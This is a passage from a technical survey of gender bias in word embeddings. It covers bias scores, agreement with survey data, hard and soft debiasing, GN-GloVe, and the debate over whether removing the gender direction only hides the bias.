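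Valentini and colleagues recommend scoring words from co-occurrence counts instead, with $\log\left(P(w\mid A)/P(w\mid B)\right)$, which is the same logarithm as in the RIPA formula but needs no embedding. On shuffled text, the score did not clearly depend on word frequency, though it leaned slightly male throughout. However, it uses only direct neighbours, so phrases like "male nurse" can distort it, and it is noisy for rare words. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues mention pilot experiments in which raw counts reproduced human associations much more weakly than embeddings did.

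Researchers who keep using embeddings can at least adjust for word frequency. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* reports that words with more masculine scores tend to be more abstract. Across its 12 models, the average correlation between masculinity and concreteness was −0.085 for single words, and controlling for frequency barely changed it (−0.091). For phrases, the correlation remained negative but shrank by more than half, from −0.252 to −0.106, after controls for frequency, length, part of speech and other properties.

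### Checking the scores against people

Surveys can test whether gender scores reflect what people believe. *The Geometry of Culture* compared projections in the Google News table with average ratings from a survey in which people placed words on a gender scale. The correlation was 0.88, much higher than the 0.51 that Bolukbasi and colleagues found for occupations, though the two figures come from different words, questions and kinds of correlation. Averaging several gender pairs gave better agreement with the survey than using any single pair.

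Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, ran a much broader check. They asked 247 people about 57 kinds of person, from "judge" to "toddler", on 17 dimensions including gender, age, race, power and links to institutions such as medicine. They compared these answers, and those from three older surveys, with scores from 12 published embeddings, using several scoring formulas including RIPA. The average correlation between embedding scores and survey answers across all combinations was 0.32.

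In Joseph and Morgan's test, embeddings reflected beliefs about gender well and beliefs about race poorly. Switching between formulas made little difference by comparison, so the theoretical advantages of RIPA over a cosine hardly show up. The choice of gender words could matter, however. When they defined the gender direction with the words on the survey's scale, which ran from "Always male" to "Always female", the correlation was about 0.5 lower than with "he" and "she". This may be partly because both "male" and "female" lie on the feminine side in the Google News table.

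Gender had an advantage in this comparison because the 57 kinds of person included "mother", "son", "girl" and others that are male or female by definition. A score that places "mother" at the feminine end is not evidence of a stereotype. More generally, embeddings did best on dimensions where the survey averages varied most between kinds of person, and Joseph and Morgan point out that a list with fewer gendered words and more racial ones might have reversed the ranking of gender and race. On the occupations from the 2016 study, which are a harder test of gender, the best combination of embedding and formula ordered 82.1% of pairs the same way people did.

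Accuracy also depended on how extreme a belief was. The best scores ranked 74.9% of comparisons correctly across their own survey, but they were almost perfect for beliefs at the ends of a scale and erratic near the middle. This agreement suggests that extreme scores reflect what people think fairly well, though it does not establish that a score predicts harm when a system uses the embedding.

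## Removing the gender direction from word vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured bias to remove it. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* sets two goals for a repaired table of word vectors. A neutral word such as "nurse" should be equally close to both words of a gender pair, and the table should stay useful, which includes keeping "father" closer to "man" than to "woman". Their main method, hard debiasing, applies Schmidt's subtraction but treats neutral and gendered words differently. *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025) still describes hard debiasing as a common starting point for debiasing research.

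### Which words count as neutral

Gendered words are much rarer than neutral ones, so Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the gendered words and treated all others as neutral. They started with 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases from the Google News table and picked out those whose dictionary definition contains a word like "female", "son" or "husband". They then reviewed these by hand and kept 218. When in doubt they called a word neutral, so "vest" counts as neutral although the dictionary defines it as a men's undergarment. The list is still debatable, since the 218 words, printed in the appendix to the 2016 study, include "lion", "feminism", "obstetrics" and "barbershop".

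To cover all 3 million entries, they trained a linear support vector machine on this list, which brought the number of gendered entries to 6,449. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time, but labeling every word neutral would also be right that often, because only 218 of the 26,377 words are gendered. Its F-score is more informative because it combines the share of words flagged as gendered that really are with the share of gendered words that the classifier finds. It was only 0.627, so if the two shares were equal, more than a third of the flagged words would be wrong and more than a third of the gendered words would be missing. Debiasing then removes gender from the gendered words the classifier misses and leaves stereotypes in the neutral words it flags.

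### Neutralise and equalise

Let $g$ be the gender direction, scaled to length one. Hard debiasing replaces every neutral word $w$ with

$$w \leftarrow \frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\|w-(w\cdot g)\,g\|} .$$

The numerator is Schmidt's vector rejection, and the division restores the vector to length one.

In the earlier table, "he" is at (2, 1), "she" is at (1, 2) and "nurse" is at (1, 3). If the gender direction is "she" minus "he", the part of "nurse" along that direction is (−1, 1), and subtracting it gives (2, 2). "Nurse" was at distance 1 from "she" and 2.24 from "he", and is now at distance 1 from both. Rescaling the new vector to length 1 gives (0.71, 0.71). In two dimensions, this procedure would put every neutral word on the same line, but in a table with 300 dimensions, words can still differ along the remaining 299.

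The equal distances depend on "he" and "she" being mirror images of each other across that line. The pair "man" at (3, 1) and "woman" at (2, 3) is not symmetric in this way, so "nurse" would still be closer to "woman". The equalising step corrects this for every pair on a chosen list. Let $x$ be the more feminine word of a pair and $y$ the other, both of length one. The method takes their midpoint $\mu$, removes its gender part to get $\nu=\mu-(\mu\cdot g)\,g$, and sets

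$$x\leftarrow \nu+\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;g, \qquad y\leftarrow \nu-\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;g .$$

The two words now differ only along $g$, by equal amounts on either side of zero, and the square root gives them length one. Here is the effect on "nurse", with all vectors scaled to length one at the start:

| Cosine of "nurse" with | Original | After neutralising | After equalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
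| she | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| man | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| woman | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The method guarantees that every neutral word is equally near both members of every equalised pair. A neutral word $w$ has $w\cdot g=0$, where $g$ is the gender direction. For an equalised pair $x$ and $y$, the difference $x-y$ is a multiple of $g$, so $w\cdot x=w\cdot y$. All the vectors have length one, so $\|w-x\|^2=2-2\,w\cdot x=2-2\,w\cdot y=\|w-y\|^2$.

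The method must measure each pair from its own midpoint because both words can lie on the same side of zero, as "male" and "female" do. If it scaled each word's own gender component to the required length instead, both words in such a pair would get the same vector.

Equalising also discards real differences between words. For example, "grandfather" can be a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation", but after equalising, "regulation" is as close to "grandmother" as to "grandfather". The benefit is that "babysit" is no longer closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather".

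### What happened to the analogies

After hard debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated their search for 150 "she" and "he" analogies. The crowd workers now called 9 of them stereotyped (6%), down from 29 (19%). The number of appropriate analogies stayed about the same. Asked for the word that is to "she" as "doctor" is to "he", the original table gave "nurse" and the debiased one gave "physician". (The search was not allowed to return "doctor".)

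The fall from 29 to 9 follows almost entirely from the algebra, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. After neutralising, the difference between any two neutral words is at right angles to the gender direction, which gives the pair a score of zero. The generator could not have produced "nurse" and "surgeon" again, however much they still had in common with gendered words. Any analogy it can still find must contain a word that was exempted from neutralising, as all nine remaining stereotypes do, including "hostess" with "bartender" and "salesperson" with "salesman".

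The documentation for Responsibly, a software library that reimplements the method, shows the same circularity with the direct bias score. The score falls from 0.073 before debiasing to about 0.000000002 after, which is zero apart from rounding, because the score measures exactly what the method subtracts.

Standard tests of quality hardly changed:

| Test | Original | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
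|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings (Rubenstein and Goodenough) | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Similarity ratings (353 word pairs) | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| Analogies | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

This is good for users but unsurprising, because the average occupation had a cosine of only 0.08 with the gender direction. For two words with projections of that size, removing the gender part and renormalising changes the cosine between them by at most slightly more than 0.01.

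Ethayarajh and colleagues (2019) tested which strongly gendered analogies survive debiasing with the extended word list. They found that 80.0% of the biased analogies survived but only 16.5% of the appropriate ones, the opposite of the intended result. They blamed the list, which includes "wolf cub" and "au lait" as gendered terms and, they say, omits "godfather".

The list has errors, but it probably can't explain these figures. An analogy between two neutralised words loses all its strength. Only 5 of the 29 stereotyped analogies from 2016 contain one of the 218 exempted words, so about a sixth of the biased analogies should have survived, but four fifths did. "Godfather" is also among the 218 words in the 2016 appendix. Ethayarajh and colleagues may have used a different version of the list, or applied it differently.

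Their alternative does not need a list of gendered words. It computes one direction from pairs like "man" and "woman" and another from biased pairs like "doctor" and "midwife", and neutralises a word only if its projection on the second direction is larger than on the first. With this rule, 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the biased ones remained. They call the rule unsupervised, although someone has to supply the biased pairs.

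Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, subtracted increasing numbers of principal components from GloVe, word2vec and FastText vectors. Direct bias fell almost to zero after they removed the first component, as it must if it is measured along the direction just removed. Scores on WEAT, the association test, fell more slowly and sometimes rose again. Meanwhile the words' nearest neighbours changed more and more, so removing further components distorted the vectors without reliably reducing measured bias.

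Kresin and colleagues describe only subtraction, and the WEAT result depends partly on the absence of the second step, equalisation. If the male and female words in a WEAT test are equalised pairs, each neutral word has the same average cosine with both sets, so its score is exactly zero. Full hard debiasing would therefore pass such a test automatically for the words on its own list.

### Soft debiasing

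Soft debiasing tries to keep distinctions like the one between "grandfather" and "grandmother". It applies a single linear transformation $T$ to every word, gendered or not. With the word vectors as the columns of $W$ and the neutral ones as the columns of $N$, it minimises

$$\|(TW)^\top(TW)-W^\top W\|_F^2+\lambda\,\|(TN)^\top(Tg)\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ means the sum of the squares of all entries. The first term penalises changes to the dot products between words. The second penalises any gender component left in the neutral words, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Only the product $X=T^\top T$ matters here, so the method amounts to choosing a new inner product, $x^\top X y$, in which neutral words are closer to perpendicular to gender. That is one of the choices that training leaves open.

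Bolukbasi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2 and report, without giving figures, that soft debiasing removed less bias than hard debiasing. The printed formula may explain this result. If $T$ only shrinks the gender direction, the best solution keeps about $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the gender part of each dot product, where $s$ is the sum of the squared projections of all words on $g$, since almost all words are neutral. For 26,377 words, even a random direction in 300 dimensions would have an $s$ of about 88, and the method would keep 99.8%. The first term easily outweighs the penalty because it adds up changes over hundreds of millions of word pairs, while the penalty covers only about 26,000 neutral words. However, the test scores moved about as much as under hard debiasing, so the program may have weighted the terms differently from the printed formula.

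A very large $\lambda$ does not turn soft debiasing into hard debiasing either, although Bolukbasi and colleagues say it does. The neutral words span the whole space, so the second term can be zero only if $T$ maps $g$ to zero. Because $T$ applies to every word, "king" and "queen" would then lose their gender component too.

*Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* proposes a simpler compromise, subtracting an adjustable share of each neutral word's projection, because full removal can erase some of a word's legitimate meaning and make text classification less accurate. Subtracting half would move "nurse" from (1, 3) to (1.5, 2.5).

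### The Debiasing Theorem

Hard debiasing comes with a guarantee about the distances between word vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues wanted a guarantee that the debiased vectors would match those learned from a body of text without the bias.

They call a word $w$ unbiased with respect to a pair $(x,y)$ if $M_{w,x}=M_{w,y}$, where $M$ is the table that training approximates. For skip-gram, $M$ is the PMI table minus a constant, so "nurse" is unbiased with respect to "she" and "he" if the ratio of "she" to "he" near "nurse" is the same as in the text overall. The Debiasing Theorem applies to any set of pairs and the span of their difference vectors (every direction that combining them can produce). It states that if we subtract from the vector of each word outside the pairs its projection on this span, then multiplying the resulting word vectors by the original context vectors gives a table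 in which each of those words is unbiased with respect to every pair.

The proof is short. Let $w'$ be the debiased vector and $x_c$ and $y_c$ the context vectors of the pair. If context vectors are copies of word vectors scaled by a constant $r$, then

$$w'\cdot x_c-w'\cdot y_c=r\,w'\cdot(x-y)=0 ,$$

because $w'$ is perpendicular to every difference in the span.

The theorem assumes that training reproduces $M$ exactly, but real embeddings have only a few hundred dimensions and do not reproduce it exactly. The errors tend to be smaller for frequent words, so this assumption is least worrying for pairs like "she" and "he".

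The premise that the context vectors are scaled copies of the word vectors is a bigger problem. In the revised version of *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, Ethayarajh and colleagues get this premise by first assuming that the two sets of vectors have the same lengths and angles, up to a common scale. Because $M$ is symmetric, the sets can then differ, apart from scale, only by a reflection that reverses the sign of some directions. They rule out reflections with a further assumption and call the conditions idealised.

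Real text does not seem to fit the assumption that context vectors are scaled copies of word vectors. If they were, $M$ would equal $r\,WW^\top$ (with one word per row of $W$), which has no negative eigenvalues. Assylbekov and Takhanov (2019), in *Context Vectors are Reflections of Word Vectors in Half the Dimensions*, computed the eigenvalues of PMI tables from two collections of Wikipedia text and found roughly as many negative as positive ones. They argue that context vectors are word vectors with the sign reversed in about half the dimensions. The exact figure of half depends on the unrealistic assumption that word vectors are random draws from a bell curve, but they observed the negative eigenvalues directly.

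Debiasing can have no effect on gender associations when the context vectors are a reflection of the word vectors. Suppose each context vector in the example is the word vector with the sign of its second number reversed, so "he" has the context vector (2, −1) and "she" has (1, −2). Subtracting "he" from "she" gives (−1, −1). The dot product of this difference with "nurse" is −4 both before neutralising, at (1, 3), and after, at (2, 2). Neutralising puts "nurse" at an equal distance from the two pronouns, but the difference between its associations with them in the reconstructed table stays the same.

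In *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, Mimno and Thompson found that the word vectors in their skip-gram models lie in a narrow cone and the context vectors point almost the opposite way, because the fake pairs push the two sets apart early in training. This is less of a problem for the theorem than the negative eigenvalues, because the proof uses only differences between context vectors, and a shift shared by all of them cancels out. In GloVe, they found that a word's two vectors are noisy copies of each other, which is much closer to what the theorem requires.

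Anyone who has kept the context vectors can avoid the problem by removing the span of the context differences $x_c-y_c$ instead. The reconstructed table is then unbiased for those pairs even if the two sets of vectors don't resemble each other.

In practice, hard debiasing also violates the theorem's other two conditions. It removes one principal component instead of the whole span, and it normalises all vectors first. Rescaling "nurse" does no harm, since a vector perpendicular to the span stays perpendicular, but rescaling the words of a pair by different amounts changes the direction of their difference. In the example, "woman" minus "man" is (−1, 2), but it points along (−1, 1.3) if both vectors are first scaled to length one.

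Even when every premise holds, the theorem covers only the listed pairs. Removing the gender direction from every word outside those pairs would make "queen", like "nurse", as close to "man" as to "woman", so people exempt gendered words. The theorem also doesn't imply that "nurse" and "receptionist" move apart, so words with similar stereotypes can still cluster together.

The phrase "equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus" is also slightly inaccurate. The procedure changes the word vector of "nurse" but not its context vector, so the reconstructed table has one value for "she" near "nurse" and another for "nurse" near "she". No text counted with symmetric windows can produce such a table. Projecting the context vectors as well would remove the mismatch.

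Editing the training text is a more literal way to make it unbiased. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) describes methods that swap paired words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", throughout the text. One version makes each swap with a probability of one half, so "nurse" should appear near "she" and "he" about equally often.

### Training gender into one coordinate

In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) objected to hard debiasing because it depends on a classifier whose mistakes carry over into the vectors, and because it permanently removes information that medicine or social science may need. They proposed GN-GloVe, a training method that reserves one coordinate for gender and is designed to keep gender out of the others. Users can then keep or drop that coordinate.

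GN-GloVe adds two terms to GloVe's usual objective. The first rewards a large gap, in the reserved coordinate, between words that are male by definition and words that are female by definition. The second applies to neutral words and acts on the remaining coordinates. There the program averages the differences between the words of known gender pairs to get a direction $v$, and penalises

$$\sum_{w\ \text{neutral}}\left(v\cdot w^{(a)}\right)^2 ,$$

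where $w^{(a)}$ is the word vector without its gender coordinate. It recalculates $v$ at the start of each pass through the data. Definitions in WordNet decide which words are male, female or neutral, so the method avoids the classifier but not the need for a list.

GN-GloVe adds terms to the GloVe objective that single out one coordinate. By design, this breaks the rotational symmetry of ordinary GloVe and gives that coordinate a meaning the others lack. The coordinate also encodes stereotypes, since "housekeeper" and "doctor" still lean in opposite directions along it.

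Zhao and colleagues projected occupation words onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". The average size of the projections was 0.080 for GloVe, 0.052 for GN-GloVe and 0.019 for hard-debiased GloVe, so by this measure GN-GloVe removed only about a third of the bias. GN-GloVe did better on a test of distinguishing gender definitions from stereotypes. Each question has four word pairs, one gendered by definition (such as "waiter" and "waitress"), one stereotyped (such as "doctor" and "nurse") and two others. The program picks the pair most like "he" and "she".

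| Table | Definitional pair chosen, all 440 questions | Stereotyped pair chosen, all 440 | Definitional pair chosen, 40 questions with unseen pairs | Stereotyped pair chosen, same 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 80.2% | 10.9% | 57.5% | 20.0% |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 84.1% | 6.4% | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| GN-GloVe | 97.7% | 1.4% | 75.0% | 15.0% |

The 97.7% mostly reflects training, because GN-GloVe had learned from 20 of the 22 definitional pairs in the test. The remaining 40 questions are fairer, but they use only two definitional pairs, so the 75.0% is a rough figure. On these questions, hard debiasing scored almost exactly what guessing among four options would give, as one would expect if the classifier had missed the words in those two pairs and the method had neutralised them.

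The extra terms lowered GN-GloVe's analogy scores by about two percentage points (68.9% against 70.8% on the word2vec questions), while its scores on most similarity tests rose slightly. A more serious limitation, noted in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, is that GN-GloVe must be trained from scratch, so it cannot remove bias from existing embeddings. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) adds that GN-GloVe and hard debiasing may not work for embeddings in curved spaces, where cosine similarity does not apply, and that it is unclear whether either method extends to languages with grammatical gender.

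## The objection that removal only hides the bias

Hard debiasing and GN-GloVe both treat a neutral word as unbiased once it has no projection on the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that this mostly hides the bias. After debiasing, "nurse" is equally close to "she" and "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", and those neighbours show that it used to be closer to "she".

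### What survived debiasing

Gonen and Goldberg compared the published hard-debiased Google News vectors with the originals, and the published GN-GloVe vectors with ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text. They excluded the words that each method lists as gendered, leaving 26,189 words in the first comparison and 47,698 in the second. They labeled each remaining word masculine or feminine by its projection on "he" minus "she" in the *undebiased* vectors. Then they measured how much of the old bias they could recover from the debiased vectors.

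For the clustering test, they used k-means to sort the 500 most masculine and 500 most feminine words into two groups by closeness, without using any labels. For the neighbour test, they counted the masculine words among each word's nearest neighbours and correlated that count with the word's original projection onto the gender direction. They repeated this for a list of professions. For the prediction test, they trained a support vector machine with a curved boundary on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words, then had it predict whether the other 4,000 were masculine or feminine.

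| Test | word2vec | Hard-debiased word2vec | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the old labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation of masculine neighbours with old bias | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same correlation for professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Labels predicted correctly | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Random guessing would score about 50% on the clustering and prediction tests. Both debiased embedding tables score well above that, so they still carry most of the information about the old labels.

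Gonen and Goldberg also ran three WEAT association tests. They used first names such as Amy and John, because the debiasing methods already deal with words like "girl" and "brother". All three associations were still statistically significant in both tables. In the hard-debiased one, the p-value was 0 for names with career and family words, 0.00016 for mathematics and arts, and 0.0467 for science and arts. A p-value doesn't give the size of an association, and they printed no figures from before debiasing. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, supply both for the same three tests:

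| Effect size, with names | word2vec | Hard-debiased word2vec | GloVe | Hard-debiased GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.89 | 1.80 | 1.81 | 1.55 |
| Mathematics and arts | 1.82 | 1.57 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Science and arts | 1.57 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.16 |

Hard debiasing barely changes the link between names and careers, but it weakens the arts associations and nearly eliminates them in GloVe. A neutralised word like "salary" has no component along the gender direction, so its remaining association with John over Amy must come from the other 299 dimensions.

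### A second coordinate

A made-up space with two coordinates shows how this can happen. "She" is at (5, 0) and "he" is at (−5, 0), so the gender direction runs along the first coordinate. The six occupations also differ in the second coordinate.

| Word | Before | After deleting the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (3, 4) | (0, 4) |
| nanny | (4, 5) | (0, 5) |
| receptionist | (2, 3) | (0, 3) |
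| captain | (−3, −4) | (0, −4) |
| mechanic | (−2, −5) | (0, −5) |
| boss | (−4, −3) | (0, −3) |

Before the deletion, "nurse" is at distance 4.5 from "she" and 8.9 from "he". Afterwards both distances are 6.4, so the table passes the test that hard debiasing sets itself. But the three words that leaned feminine all have a positive second coordinate and the other three a negative one. A classifier that used to look at the sign of the first coordinate can look at the sign of the second and still get all six right. The nearest neighbours of "nurse" are still "nanny" and "receptionist". (Rescaling the vectors to length one, as hard debiasing does, would even put each group of three on a single point.)

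The direction doesn't include the second coordinate because "she" and "he" have the same value there. But across the occupations the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.95, so either can be predicted closely from the other. Deleting a direction removes each word's position along it but leaves any other coordinates that correlate with that position across the rest of the vocabulary.

The second coordinate could stand for how womanly people think a job is. The geometry would be the same if it stood for whether the job consists of looking after people, which would be a fact about the work.

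### Does it follow that the bias is still there?

Getting from these results to "the bias remains" takes four claims:

1. After debiasing, words that used to lean the same way still group together.
2. The old projection is a good label for bias.
3. The words group together because of gender.
4. A program that uses the table could exploit the grouping.

It is well established that the words still group together, but how strongly varies between studies. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) repeated the clustering test on three Dutch embedding tables, and hard debiasing lowered the accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. Wang and colleagues, however, also using 500 words from each side, found that only 74.3% of the clustered words matched their labels in hard-debiased word2vec, and 62.1% in hard-debiased GloVe. One possible reason for the gap is that Gonen and Goldberg labelled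 words by "he" minus "she", whereas hard debiasing deletes the principal component of ten pairs. Because the two directions differ, part of the labelling direction survives the deletion. For GN-GloVe, Wang and colleagues got a higher figure than Gonen and Goldberg, 100% (99.7% without its gender coordinate) against 85.6%.

The labels are a weaker point. Gonen and Goldberg call the projection only an indicator of bias, but they use it as the correct label when they score the clusters. The feminine words at the top of their list include "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding", whose connection with women is hardly a stereotype. Five of the ten masculine words they print ("rookie", "training camp", "journeyman", "teammates" and "knee surgery") could come from sports news. K-means may partly be separating sports news from fashion and health.

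Choosing the most extreme words also inflates the scores. A control would measure how much by picking the 500 words at each end of a direction unrelated to gender, say from "cold" to "hot", deleting that direction, and testing whether the two groups still separate. Gonen and Goldberg did not run this control, and it seems nobody has published one.

Some algebra gives a partial substitute. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the word vectors and $g$ any direction of length one. After deleting $g$, the best linear formula can still recover from the rest of each vector a share

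$$R^2 = 1-\frac{1}{(g^\top\Sigma g)\,(g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g)}$$

of the variance in the deleted projections. This share is zero only if $g$ happens to be a principal component of the whole vocabulary. Suppose the words spread twice as far along half of the principal components as along the other half. For a typical random direction in 300 dimensions, $R^2$ is then about 0.36, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.6 between the recovered and the deleted projections.

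If the words also form a bell-shaped cloud, that correlation is enough to guess the correct side for 70% of all 26,189 words, 90% of the 5,000 most extreme, and 96% of the 1,000 most extreme. A meaningless direction in a moderately uneven space could therefore produce something like the 88.88% that Gonen and Goldberg report. A classifier that has to learn the formula from 1,000 words would do somewhat worse, and the calculation is of little use for predicting how k-means would do, because k-means finds a split only if it is prominent. Still, one should expect high accuracy on extreme words after deleting almost any direction. The professions are better evidence because nobody picked them for being extreme, and the correlation for them was still 0.606.

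The claim that gender *causes* the grouping is the hardest to establish. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* gives the example of "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean strongly male but are similar because both concern mathematics. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, suggest that the surviving groups may reflect different types of occupation that line up with stereotypes, but they did not test this. George, Chew and Needell (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, add that nobody knows how far apart stereotyped words *should* be, since a word's ordinary meaning often hints at its stereotype. A clustering score of 50% is therefore the wrong target, because a good table would place "breastfeeding" closer to "mums" than to "rookie".

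A program that exploits these groups of words can still harm people. Gonen and Goldberg's example is a résumé classifier trained on past hiring decisions that favoured men. The classifier is not given the applicant's gender, but it can learn to favour some masculine-leaning words and extend the preference to others nearby. The harm to a rejected applicant is the same whether those words are close together because of stereotypes or because of sport. The experiments therefore provide much stronger evidence that gender is still easy to recover than that the stereotypes remain.

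### What the earlier work had promised

Bolukbasi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They named indirect bias in 2016, and one of their stated goals was to reduce gender associations among neutral words. They also repeated their softball test after hard debiasing. The five occupations closest to the softball end were now "pitcher", "infielder", "major leaguer", "bookkeeper" and "investigator". This was a clear improvement because "receptionist" and "waitress" had dropped out, although "bookkeeper" remained.

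Gonen and Goldberg acknowledge this in a footnote, but say that the 2016 study treats indirect bias mostly as a nuance, doesn't measure its extent before and after debiasing, and offers no method against it. The last complaint goes a little too far, given the softball result. The complaint about measurement is fair, and the study's score β could not have measured the indirect bias left after debiasing. β compares two words' similarity with and without the gender direction, so once that direction is removed, β is exactly zero for every pair of neutralised words, however tightly they cluster. Gonen and Goldberg instead measured the similarity that remains after the direction is removed.

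Ethayarajh and colleagues replied that their Debiasing Theorem's guarantee covers only the word pairs on its list, and that this may explain why words still cluster by gender. This is a correct defence of the theorem but an incomplete explanation of the clustering, because adding more pairs of the same kind need not help. In the invented space, "woman" and "man" or "aunt" and "uncle" could join the list, but as long as they differ only in the first coordinate, the occupations would stay where they are. Removing the second coordinate would require adding a pair like "nurse" and "mechanic".

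### Three meanings of "bias remains"

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "bias" for three measurable things. Bias can remain in *projections*, if "nurse" is still closer to "she" than to "he". It can remain in *neighbours*, if the words nearest to "nurse" are mostly ones that leaned feminine before removal. It can also remain in *what can be predicted*, if some classifier can predict from the vector of "nurse" which way the word leaned before removal.

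Projections and neighbours can change independently. James and Alvarez-Melis (2019), in *Probabilistic Bias Mitigation in Word Embeddings*, measured both on fastText vectors. Their neighbour score is 0 if a word has as many masculine-leaning as feminine-leaning neighbours and 0.5 if all its neighbours lean the same way.

| Treatment | Average projection | Neighbour imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.895 | 0.323 |
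| Deleting the gender direction | 0.096 | 0.328 |
| Balancing the neighbours | 1.705 | 0.083 |

Deleting the direction removed nearly all of the projection and left the neighbours as lopsided as before. Balancing the neighbours did roughly the opposite.

Prediction is the most demanding of the three standards. Counting the labels of a word's neighbours and checking the sign of its projection are both ways to predict its label, so if no classifier can beat guessing, neither of these can. But even when words have balanced neighbours and zero projections, another classifier can still find a pattern.

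### Attempts to break up the groups

Du and Joseph (2020), in *MDR Cluster-Debias*, suspected that word pairs give the wrong direction. They collected the 1,000 nearest neighbours of "he" and of "she" in GloVe, took the first principal component of those 2,000 words, and removed it from the whole table. K-means then matched the old labels for only 53% of words, close to guessing, but a classifier with a curved boundary still predicted 80% of them. When they first re-embedded the words with a method meant to flatten curved structure, the classifier also fell to about 52%. The cost was high, because a program that judges whether film reviews are positive dropped from 80.9% to 68.5% accuracy with the new vectors. (Their figure of 92.5% for hard-debiased GloVe is not a fair baseline, since they copied it from Gonen and Goldberg, who had measured it on word2vec.)

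Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to word frequency. When they duplicated sentences containing "boy" and retrained GloVe, the length of the difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". They therefore remove one extra principal component before applying hard debiasing. They try each candidate and choose the one that gives the lowest clustering score, which was the second component in GloVe and the eighth in word2vec. This procedure does not test whether the component is related to word frequency.

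The method in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* pushes each word away from its suspect neighbours, which are those among its 100 nearest that have a high β with it. It also pulls the word towards its original position to preserve its meaning. The study scores a table by the share of suspect neighbours, giving more weight to words that are suspect neighbours of others. James and Alvarez-Melis combine their neighbour balancing with a step that makes a word about equally probable given "he" and given "she".

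In *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, Kenna (2021) trained word2vec against an adversary, a second program that tries to predict each word's gender projection from its vector. The training penalises vectors that make the adversary's predictions more accurate.

| Method and table | Score | Original | Gender direction removed | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra component, GloVe | Clusters matching labels | 100% | 62.1% | 55.5% |
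| Extra component, word2vec | Clusters matching labels | 99.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| Pushing neighbours away, GloVe | Suspect neighbours | 0.115 | 0.069 | 0.040 |
| Balancing neighbours and pronouns, fastText | Neighbour imbalance | 0.323 | 0.328 | 0.034 |
| Adversary, one short book | Clusters matching labels | 99.4% | 88.9% | 66% |

These gains look better than they are, because most of the methods optimise something very close to the score in the table. Wang and colleagues choose their component by the same clustering test they report. On a test they did not optimise, the association of names with career and family in GloVe, the extra component lowered the effect size only from 1.55 to 1.53. Kenna trained on Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, which yields 1,312 words, far too few to show much about ordinary tables, and did not check whether the vectors were still useful.

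The method in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) reduces the share of biased neighbours of the name "molly" to zero, removing words like "housewife" from the list. This perfect score means little, because "molly" is still close to other female names, and through them it stays connected to stereotypically female professions.

George and colleagues took lists of stereotypically masculine and feminine adjectives from psychology ("handsome" and "forceful", "sentimental" and "fussy") and lists of professions dominated by men or by women in labour statistics. They used WEAT to test whether the masculine adjectives lie closer to the masculine professions. In GloVe they did, with a median effect size of 1.140 over ten training runs. Because this test doesn't rely on the old projection onto a gender direction, it is the best evidence that neutral words are linked along gendered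 lines. It doesn't rule out innocent explanations. For example, "sympathetic" may lie close to "therapist" because being sympathetic is part of a therapist's job.

Their remedy corrects the word counts before training. Suppose a text calls male engineers handsome three times as often as female ones, and mentions twice as many male engineers. With equal numbers of men and women, "handsome" would occur near "engineer" only

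$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot 3+\tfrac12\cdot 1}{\tfrac23\cdot 3+\tfrac13\cdot 1}=\frac67$$

as often, so the method reduces the count accordingly. It estimates whether a passage concerns a man or a woman from all the nearby words, because most passages contain neither "he" nor "she".

The correction lowered the median effect size for adjectives and professions from 1.140 to 0.810, while randomly swapping gendered words in the text lowered it only to 1.029. For adjectives with mathematics and arts, the correction lowered the effect size from 1.306 to 1.137, while swapping raised it to 1.382. The weak result for swapping makes sense, because changing "he" to "she" in a sentence about a handsome engineer leaves "handsome" next to "engineer". An embedding can therefore learn to associate the two words even from text with perfectly balanced pronouns. George and colleagues call their results modest, and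 the ranges over the ten runs overlap.

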